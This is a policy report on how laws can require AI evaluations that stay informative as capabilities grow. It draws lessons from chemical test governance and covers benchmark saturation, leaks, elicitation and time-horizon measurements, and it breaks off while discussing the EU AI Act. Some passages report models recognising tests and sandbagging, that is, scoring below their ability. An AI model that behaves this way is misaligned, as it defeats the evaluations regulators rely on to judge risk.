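# Keeping legally required AI evaluations valid as AI capabilities grow

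## What required AI evaluations are, and how chemical safety tests are governed

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. The developer, a government institute or an outside firm may run the test. Its purpose is to find out what the model can do, or tends to do, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Most of this testing is voluntary. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the science, says that companies and governments already base some major release decisions partly on such tests. It also says that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal duties.

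AI models change faster than laws, so regulators may learn little from a legally required test a year after a legislature writes it down. Governments have faced a similar problem with chemicals. Companies must supply safety data on the substances they sell, and the science behind the tests keeps changing. Since 1981, an international system has kept the tests usable across borders.

### One evaluation, and the four things a law might fix

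One of the simplest of these evaluations is a biology knowledge test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It has more than 280 open-ended questions, which the institute keeps private, on tasks such as designing an experiment or reading the output of a computational tool. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with a biology PhD or comparable experience scored 38%. The institute gives a model the same questions, normally ten times, and compares its score with the human score. In 2022 models scored about 40% below the human score. They first beat it in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% above it, or roughly 61% of the marks.

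That 38% is only a comparison with people, and no law attaches any consequence to it. A legislature that wanted to base a requirement on this test could specify any of four things in law: the risk, the method, the test items and the pass mark.

The risk is the harm that the test is meant to warn about. A model's knowledge of biology is not harmful in itself, so the law would have to name what that knowledge could lead to, such as the model helping an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a template in which the developer states the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capabilities that would help.

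The method is how the tester runs the test: which version of the model is used, whether its safeguards are on, what tools it has, and how much computing time and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation", and it can change scores a lot. On SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 good scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools and break up a job) raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best models with only a basic scaffold. A law that specified the problems but not the scaffolding would have left a large influence on the scores unspecified.

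The test items are the questions or tasks, in this case the 280-odd biology questions. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule. A law could list the items, cite a published set or leave the choice to an agency.

The pass mark is the result at which extra safeguards, a delay or a refusal becomes mandatory. Developers currently set largely their own pass marks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to get developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

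A law that fixes all four in detail is easy to enforce but soon out of date. If a 2023 statute had set the pass mark at the PhD score, leading models would have crossed it within about a year, and after that regulators would have learned little from seeing another model cross it. This would have happened before the test reached saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Printing the questions in the statute would make matters worse, because they could end up in developers' training data and inflate the scores.

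A similar problem already affects a cruder measure, the amount of computing power used to train a model, which some rules use to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

A law can also specify too little. If it requires only that developers assess serious risks, a developer could comply while using an old set of questions, making little effort at elicitation, testing a version with the safeguards on and choosing the pass mark after seeing the score. A 2024 review of AI rules and proposals by Convergence Analysis, a research group, found that many left unclear which assessments were required, who would do them or what level of risk was acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs, in an essay on evaluations as a tool of government,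 observe that the companies that build AI also have a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations. A vague law therefore lets developers choose the test, even though they have the most to gain from an easy one.

So any of the four things can be changed without changing the others. A legislature can write the risk into the statute, where it will remain valid for years, and leave the test items to a body that can replace them in weeks. The important questions are then who that body is, what it must show before it changes a test, and who has to accept the result. Chemical regulation has established answers to all three, though the procedures are not always quick.

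### How a chemical gets tested

*Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* puts the number of substances in production worldwide at around 100,000. No government could test them all itself, and governments mostly don't try to. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, a company that wants to make or import a potentially hazardous substance in large amounts must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, according to *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), an early outline of the comparison with AI. The company is also responsible for producing the safety data.

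A company that has to show whether a new substance can cause a skin allergy can pay a laboratory to test it under a Test Guideline, an internationally agreed description of how to do the test. One of these, Guideline 497 from 2021, combines several tests that need no animals. The tests cover separate steps in an allergic reaction by checking whether the substance binds to proteins, activates the main cells of the outer skin, or activates a type of immune cell. None of these tests is enough by itself to classify a substance, according to Kojima (2025), in *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines*. The guideline gives a rule for combining the results to classify the substance as a strong sensitiser, a weaker sensitiser or neither.

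The company then sends the results to the regulator, who judges whether the study is sound and what action to take. The laboratory must follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of quality rules for running and recording studies. Under an arrangement called Mutual Acceptance of Data, other participating countries must also accept the results.

Set beside the biology questions, the allergy test divides up like this:

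| What a law might fix | AI test of biology knowledge | Chemical test for skin allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Help with making a biological weapon, for example | Allergic skin reactions |
| Method | Model version, tools, attempts, safeguards on or off | The procedure in the Test Guideline |
| Test items | More than 280 private questions | The cells and protein fragments that the laboratory exposes to the substance |
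| Pass mark | None in law; a human score of 38% for comparison | A set rule that sorts substances into classes; the regulator decides what follows |

In both columns, the company pays for the work or could pay for it. Unlike the AI company, the chemical company does not write the procedure or the rule for reading the result, and it does not decide what the result means for the public. For example, it cannot choose to sell a strong sensitiser without a warning label.

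### The bodies that look after the tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopts the Test Guidelines. In November 2024, Kojima counted 76 of them on human health, 31 of which used no animals. Each member country has national coordinators. In the United States, they collect comments on draft guidelines and represent the country at an annual meeting, according to the National Toxicology Program's *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities*. The OECD argues that data from agreed and validated methods are less open to dispute and give companies and regulators more legal certainty.

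Validating a chemical safety test means showing that it is reliable (people get the same result when they repeat it) and relevant (people can learn something about the real effect from the result) for a stated purpose. An American and a European public body do much to organise this work.

The American one is the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods, or ICCVAM. According to ICCVAM's history, fifteen federal agencies made up the standing committee in 1997, and Congress made it permanent in December 2000. It exists because different agencies need similar tests and would otherwise review them separately. Under the *ICCVAM Authorization Act of 2000*, a recommendation from the committee is a summary report of what scientific experts found when they reviewed a test. The committee's power is modest because an agency can reject a recommendation on grounds listed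 in the law (text on Counsel Stack), including that the new test would yield less or poorer data than the current one, or that it does not meet the agency's needs under its mandate. In June 2026, the committee's support office moved into a new unit of the National Institutes of Health, set up to develop and validate methods that do not rely on animals (NIH, 2026).

The European body began as the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM) and is now called EURL ECVAM. It is part of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and is based in Ispra, Italy. *Duties and Tasks of the Union Reference Laboratory* (2010), an annex to the EU directive on laboratory animals, makes it responsible for coordinating validation across the Union, keeping public databases of alternative methods, and getting legislators, regulators, industry and scientists to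 talk to each other. Unlike ICCVAM, it also does its own research.

Japan founded a similar centre in 2005, and in 2009 the American, European and Japanese bodies joined with Health Canada to avoid repeating one another's studies. In one case Kojima describes, Japanese groups ran validation studies on two new versions of an allergy test that uses mice, ICCVAM arranged an independent review of the results, and the OECD adopted both versions in 2010. All three dealt only with the tests, while national regulators decided whether a particular chemical could go on sale.

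AI already has some of these parts. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a mid-2026 article on the OECD's AI site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or similar body. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Several institutes have formed an international network, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes as working on the science of evaluation. The network's role is closer to that of ICCVAM and ECVAM than to the OECD's, because it does not adopt tests whose results its members must accept.

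### What the comparison is good for, and where it breaks down

In both AI and chemicals, private companies do most of the testing and hold most of the evidence, while the public bears much of the risk. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on American environmental regulation, reports that DuPont toxicologists linked the compounds now known as PFAS to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and that the company suppressed the evidence. AI developers also know things about their models that outsiders do not, including the results of internal tests. This isn't evidence that they are hiding comparable harms, but it is a reason for a regulator to want some control over how companies test and what they have to hand over.

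The science is also contested in both fields. The same essay describes how, in the 1970s, American agencies drew widely different risk estimates from identical studies of a chemical because they made different assumptions about how to extrapolate from high doses in rats to low doses in people. A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report left the scientific dispute unresolved, but it distinguished assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, so that political choices could not be presented as measurements. An AI developer that picks the test, runs it and then declares the model fit for release does not keep those two steps separate. And since companies sell both chemicals and AI models across borders, each country that writes its own test raises the cost of complying without necessarily making anyone safer.

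Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* drew on experts in eight fields, from civil aviation to bank stress tests. They reported that strict testing before release gives strong assurance but costs a lot and adapts slowly, and that early design choices are hard to undo. Microsoft develops AI, so it has an interest in how strict the rules are, but the warning also applies to the chemical system, and an AI testing system that borrows from it will probably be somewhat slow to adapt too.

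Three differences limit how much can carry over from chemical testing to AI evaluations. The first is that a chemical stays the same between tests, and a chemist can check whether the product is the same substance as the sample tested. An AI developer may keep adjusting a model after the test, and small changes can alter how safe it is, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say whether the version they tested is the version they released.

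A chemical also cannot recognise a test, so making a Test Guideline public does not change how the chemical behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models, by contrast, have become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have scored below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Publishing a test procedure, which is a strength in toxicology, can therefore weaken an AI evaluation.

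Finally, unlike chemicals, AI models come out in stronger versions every few months. The oldest test in Kojima's list of non-animal methods, which uses bacteria to detect damage to genes, became a guideline in 1983 and was still listed in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best AI models almost never finished software tasks that take a person an hour in late 2023, but finished more than 40% of them by mid-2025.

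## How an AI evaluation stops giving useful information

By 2025 the best AI models scored well above human experts on the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions. Their scores were still well below the maximum, so the institute could keep using the questions to compare models' knowledge of biology, but it could no longer use them to show that a leading model knew less than a trained scientist.

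A test can become useless for ranking models while it still works for ruling out a danger, or the reverse. Ranking requires scores that differ by more than chance would produce, whereas ruling out a danger requires a low score on something the dangerous act depends on. For example, if a model can't spot the error in a routine laboratory procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through making a pathogen. A high score doesn't prove that the model could do so, because making a pathogen also takes materials, manual skill and time, which a set of questions doesn't test. So a danger test gives a firm answer only while models do badly on it. Once they do well, the result is inconclusive and the regulator has to decide on other grounds.

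Evaluations lose their value in at least five ways: models' scores approach the maximum, the questions leak into training data, the tasks are too unlike real use, the testers fail to get the model's best performance, or the test becomes too expensive or slow to run. Some of these problems raise scores and others lower them. On a test for dangerous capabilities, an inflated score leads to unnecessary caution, while a score that is too low can lead a regulator to let through a model it should have held back.

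### Measuring saturation

Evaluators often call a benchmark saturated without saying how they decided. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score achievable in practice. Matching human performance is not enough, because models can outscore people and still differ from one another.

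Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if its scores bunch together well below the ceiling. Such a benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model appears. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an example in their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

To put a number on saturation, they take the scores of the best model (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅) and ask how large the gap is compared with the noise. The noise is the standard error, roughly how far a score would move if the evaluator drew a different set of similar questions. The calculation has three steps:

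- Standard error of the difference: SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ), where m depends on the number of questions
- Gap relative to the noise: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- Saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

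Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and the best model scores 97% while the fifth-best scores 95%, a difference of four questions. If m is 200, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points for the better model and 1.5 for the other. The standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points, roughly the same size as the gap itself. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large nearly a third of the time. To be significant at the usual 95% confidence level, the gap would have to be about 3.8 points, or the benchmark would need around 740 questions. Because both models answered the same questions, an evaluator can detect somewhat smaller gaps by comparing them question by question. The index is 0.35, which is only moderate saturation.

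By default, though, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, so 200 questions count as about 14. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise nearly always look unsaturated. With that setting, the standard error of the difference rises to 7.4 points and the index to 0.93, which gives the same two scores a very different label, "very high saturation".

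When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated, and a regulator who wanted to use it to decide when to withdraw a test would first have to choose the value of m. The formula also leaves out the second half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models all scored about 20% would also get a high value.

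Even so, a rough estimate of noise is better than none, and most benchmark papers don't include one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and in widely cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and reasonably current public tables of results, and added some others to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers then recorded the features of the final 60 benchmarks.

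Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It affected 42.9% of those released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, while the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together, age and the number of questions were the two most consistent predictors.

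The figure for young benchmarks is probably more worrying for a legislator. More than four in ten were saturated within two years of release, and a statute can easily take longer than that to draft, pass and bring into force.

The study also tested several design choices that people expect to keep a benchmark useful for longer:

| Design choice | Less saturation? | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
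| Having experts select or write the questions | Yes, at comparable ages | Suggestive; age still differs between the groups |
| Using more questions | Yes | Partly built in, since the number of questions is in the formula |
| Keeping the questions private | No clear difference | Weak; only 4 of the 60 were private |
| Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference | Better; 31 against 28, of similar age |
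| Covering several languages | Not after allowing for age | The 16 multilingual benchmarks averaged 33 months old, the English ones 49 |
| Avoiding questions built from a template | No significant difference | 46 against 14, of similar age |

The result on private questions matters a lot for regulation because the UK AI Security Institute and others rely on secrecy. Akhtar and Reuel state in their slides that private test sets have no protective effect, but four benchmarks are too few to support a claim that strong. Their explanation is plausible, though. Once developers know what kind of question a benchmark contains, they can train a model on similar ones without seeing the originals. Secrecy may therefore keep answers out of the training data without keeping the test difficult.

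Akhtar and colleagues also describe benchmarks such as Dynabench, whose makers keep collecting new and deliberately difficult items, as more resistant to going stale. A law that names a fixed set of questions can't easily benefit from this. According to the slides, static lists of benchmarks in governance may be especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go stale.

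Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts in many disciplines, shows how quickly an evaluation can become less useful. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues, who introduced the exam, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for the company's newest model. That model had access to tools, which may account for some of the rise. The exam can still separate strong models from weak ones, but if a regulator had set a pass mark of 50% in early 2025 because it seemed comfortably out of reach, that mark would have been useful for less than two years.

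A saturated benchmark has served its purpose if its questions are sound and the models have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem when evaluators can't tell whether the models have mastered the task or the test is no longer sensitive enough to measure differences in ability. Flawed questions make it harder to tell.

### Leaked and faulty questions

An evaluation question leaks when it, or a close copy, ends up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This can happen by accident because developers collect much of their training data from the public internet, where many benchmarks are also available.

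SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from the SWE-bench software problems, had two faults that distorted its scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code during training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks that models kept failing had faulty automatic checks, which rejected working solutions. Because these leaks raised scores and the faulty checks lowered them, a plateau on the benchmark was weak evidence that models had stopped improving. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, 40 had documented problems, including leaks, wrong answers and ambiguous questions.

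If leaks inflate a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, the first effect is excessive caution, which costs the developer money but doesn't put the public at risk. A worse effect is that evaluators who know the test has leaked may dismiss a high score as memorisation when the ability is real. For a test of good behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, a leak is dangerous from the start because an inflated score makes the model look safer than it is.

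Some benchmark makers respond by replacing the questions regularly. Ulurmak and Kurban give the example of LiveBench, which draws on recent material that older models can't have seen. But a March score and a September score then come from different questions, so a regulator can't compare the scores until someone shows that the two sets of questions are equally hard.

### Tasks that are too unlike real use

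A test can have sound, secret and difficult questions and still measure the wrong thing. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

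Those 27 hours refer to tasks whose answers METR can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes how models did on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks that call for judgment too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

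Benchmarks can overstate models' abilities because they tend to cover the work that models have practised most. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and evaluators prefer the same kind of task because it is easy to score.

How much benchmarks overstate models' performance on real work is in dispute. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. He finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. But others inferred those benchmark estimates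 from a composite of many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR's direct measurements, and a company's employees may not count success as METR does. The finding that models do worse on companies' internal tasks than benchmarks suggest seems well supported, but the factor of 33 is much less so.

Artificial tasks can cause a test to overstate or understate a model's danger. A model that answers written questions about virology may be little help to someone working in a laboratory, in which case the test overstates the danger. But a purely written test would miss the danger of a model that was mediocre at exams and unusually good at coaching a beginner through a practical problem.

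### Weak elicitation

Testers who put too little effort into elicitation will underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that completed half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that completed 40% with basic scaffolding would be exempt, even though better scaffolding could have raised its score to about 55% if it helped as much as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's SWE-bench tests.

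Underestimating a model's capabilities is a worse failure than saturation because it is harder to detect. When a model scores 97%, a regulator can see that the test no longer rules anything out. But a low score from a cursory test looks the same as one from a thorough test, unless the tester reports in detail what was tried. Even an honest and thorough result can go out of date, because users keep finding better ways to work with a model after its release. A score will also understate what a model could do in real use if the model can recognise the test and performs below its ability there.

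### Tests that cost too much or take too long

Replacing saturated tests with harder ones costs more with each generation. METR's method depends on knowing how long tasks take people, so longer tasks mean paying skilled people for more hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of fifty new 32-hour tasks, each attempted by two people. They would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. According to the essay, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost $100,000.

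Each additional year of useful results also costs more than the last. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. An evaluator who builds tasks ten times as long as those today's best model can complete therefore gains about a year before models catch up, and must then pay people to do tasks ten times as long again.

The tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. The revised version of the test, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate the times for the rest.

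With few long tasks and uncertain timings, the results for the best models became very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. If a law had required extra safeguards above a horizon of 24 hours, this measurement could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 needed them.

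Near the ceiling, the choice of statistical method also matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Difficulty for models barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

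The overall trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for the uncertainty in METR's human timings and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is tolerable for forecasting AI progress, which depends on the slope, but a regulator applying a threshold has to know where one particular model stands on the day its developer wants to release it.

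### Danger tests in 2026

Developers describe their pre-deployment evaluations in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model offered in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for approved users. The cybersecurity tests could still rank models, and Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. But Anthropic did not use the results to argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. It called the model's cyber capabilities the strongest of any it had released, and relied on filters that block risky requests to Fable, set with a wider margin for error than before.

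Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and Anthropic judged that the model had reached it. The higher one is the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of this. By then, a test that might once have ruled out both dangers could at best help rule out the second.

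The evidence on the higher threshold comes partly from trials with people, which are closer to real use than a set of questions but much slower to run. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, from November, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of one such trial. Participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the help of Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

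The same trial also had reassuring results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The test is far from saturated, at least on feasibility. But the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the products and tools around the model and not necessarily to the model itself. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect weak elicitation, which better software could fix. And because bacteriophages don't infect people, inferring weapons risk from these results depends on expert judgment.

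Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the higher threshold, but he complains that he can't tell what result would have shown that it had. The scores go up with each model, and the company decides that they are not yet high enough. He is not convinced that this method would give advance warning of a model that does reach the threshold.

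## How a law can require a test without fixing its content

When a company chooses both the test and the score that counts as dangerous, as Anthropic does for biological weapons, outsiders have little basis for holding it accountable. A legislature can take over part of that choice by requiring a particular test. Someone then has to change the requirement when the test stops being informative, and how the law is written largely determines who does this and how long it takes.

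### Seven ways to refer to a test

The table lists the most rigid technique first, followed by looser ones. The secret test comes last because its strictness depends entirely on the agency that runs it.

| How the law refers to the test | Who can change the test | How fast | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute describes it | The legislature | Usually years | The test goes out of date and stays compulsory |
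| A dated reference to an outside standard | Whoever can amend the rule that cites it | Months to years | Companies must use an edition that the standards body has replaced |
| An undated reference to an outside standard | The standards body | As soon as it publishes a new edition | An outside committee changes companies' legal duties |
| A list that an agency amends | The agency | Months to years | The agency falls behind |
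| A duty to use the "state of the art" | Researchers, in effect; regulators and courts settle disputes | Continuously | Nobody is sure what the duty requires |
| The developer's own published framework | The developer | Days | The developer chooses an easy test |
| A test that an agency keeps secret | The agency | Days to months | Outsiders can't tell whether the test is any good |

The US Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960 includes a specific test in the statute itself. Under one of its criteria, a substance is "highly toxic" if a single oral dose of 50 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills at least half of a group of ten or more white rats within fourteen days. Congress also specified that each rat should weigh between 200 and 300 grams. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the Act, tells companies that they don't have to test on animals to comply,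 but only Congress can remove the rat test from the definition.

A law can require a test without fixing its content by citing a document that another body maintains. The reference can be dated, meaning it names a specific edition, or undated. A US federal agency must use a dated reference when it incorporates an outside publication into its rules, so later revisions to the approved edition have no legal force until the agency amends the rule.

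With an undated reference, revisions to the standard take effect automatically. This is quick, but it lets an unelected committee change what companies must do. That would be a particular worry in AI, because many of the people who know how to write evaluations work for the developers and would probably hold a good share of the committee's seats.

A law can require people to follow the state of the art without referring to a specific document. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined such wording in a 1978 case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The court reasoned that if a law refers to the generally recognised rules of technology, officials only have to find out what most practitioners do, but the law will lag behind new developments. A law that refers to the state of technology keeps up with them, but officials and judges then have to settle disagreements between engineers.

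The Atomic Energy Act used the stricter phrase "state of science and technology", which requires operators to take whatever precautions are necessary according to the latest science. If engineers can't yet provide them, the authority must refuse the licence. The court upheld the phrase because it thought rigid rules in the statute would hold back safety as the technology developed.

### How the EU keeps its list of chemical tests

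The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, mostly specifies what a company has to find out about a substance, such as whether it causes skin allergies. Its annexes list these properties, and the list gets longer when the amount the company makes or imports reaches 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

Article 13 covers how to find these things out. The European Commission's *Level of validation of NAMs* (2023), slides on methods that replace or reduce animal tests, summarises the three options. A company can use a method in the Test Methods Regulation (440/2008), another international method that the Commission or the European Chemicals Agency recognises as appropriate, or any other method that meets conditions in one of the annexes. So a company can use a test that isn't in the Regulation, but with a bigger risk that the agency will reject the result.

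For its first fifteen years, the Test Methods Regulation consisted mostly of test procedures. Most were equivalent to OECD Test Guidelines, but the European Commission reproduced each one in full in every official EU language. The Commission needed the opinion of a committee of member states before changing anything, and it made changes in batches. One update, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/735* (2017), covered 20 new or revised methods.

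In the draft of a later reform, *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX* (2022), the European Commission acknowledged that copying out the full descriptions had caused delays and that new methods came in only after "a prolonged period of time". It also acknowledged that the EU versions were often out of line with the current international ones and that companies were unsure which version to use.

Most of the figures on the length of the delay come from Cruelty Free International, a group that campaigns against animal testing and took the matter to the European Ombudsman in 2018. The group's announcement of the inquiry, *European Ombudsman investigates our complaint over delays in adopting alternatives*, puts the average delay between a method's validation and its appearance in EU law at four years, including the time the OECD took. *Our complaint leads to EU plans to speed up process*, which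 the group wrote while the Commission was consulting on the reform, attributes up to three years to the EU alone. It counts 25 of the 66 human health tests as out of date, some by up to five years.

The official record supports the general point, though a campaign group has reason to stress the worst cases. The adopted reform, the European Commission's *Reglamento (UE) 2023/464 de la Comisión* (2023, in Spain's official gazette), has a table that pairs each international method with its EU counterpart, if there was one. The 2019 versions of an OECD eye test and a light-sensitivity test had no counterpart, and neither did the 2018 version of an inhalation test. The EU therefore took more than three years to list the first two methods and more than four to list the third.

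The Ombudsman ruled in January 2019 that there had been no maladministration. But Cruelty Free International's *European Ombudsmen asks Commission to speed up adoption of non-animal alternatives* quotes recommendations that the Commission simplify the process and, where feasible, do its own preparatory work while the OECD was still working on a method.

The reform of March 2023 replaced the copied guidelines with references to them. For each property, the regulation now has a table of accepted methods, and each entry gives little more than a title, a number and usually a year. ALTEX's *European Commission adopts further NAMs for REACH testing* (2023) reports that the Commission adopted some 100 new and updated methods at once. According to the article, later guidelines should reach EU law much faster because nobody has to reproduce and translate them any more.

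They have arrived somewhat faster since the reform. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2573* (2025), the European Commission's amendment of December 2025, brought in OECD guidelines from 2024 and took effect in January 2026. That is a lag of between one and two years, compared with up to three before the reform by the campaigners' count. Part of the lag remains because the references to OECD guidelines specify a year. In 2024 the OECD corrected seven guidelines that were already on the EU's list, and the Commission had to amend the regulation before the corrected versions replaced the old ones. The Commission still has to consult, get the committee's opinion and publish, even when it changes only the year in a reference.

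In the same table, the Commission cites fire and explosion tests from a United Nations manual without naming an edition. It could have used undated references for the OECD guidelines too, but it kept control over each revision and accepted the resulting delay.

A wait of one to two years does little harm when the test is a cell assay, because the chemicals don't become more toxic in the meantime. It would do much more harm with AI, because at the rate METR reported in November, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in two years. An AI regulator that copied the EU's reformed procedure exactly would still be citing tests for models at least a generation older than those on sale.

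### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a numerical threshold to determine which models have extra duties, requires state-of-the-art testing of those models, and lets officials run their own tests.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations of computing to train it. Negotiators settled on this figure in December 2023, and it appears not to have changed since. The Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within a few months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. As noted earlier, the threshold leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers. Officials have a fairly quick way to correct this, but it doesn't help much if they don't use it or can't agree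 on a better measure.

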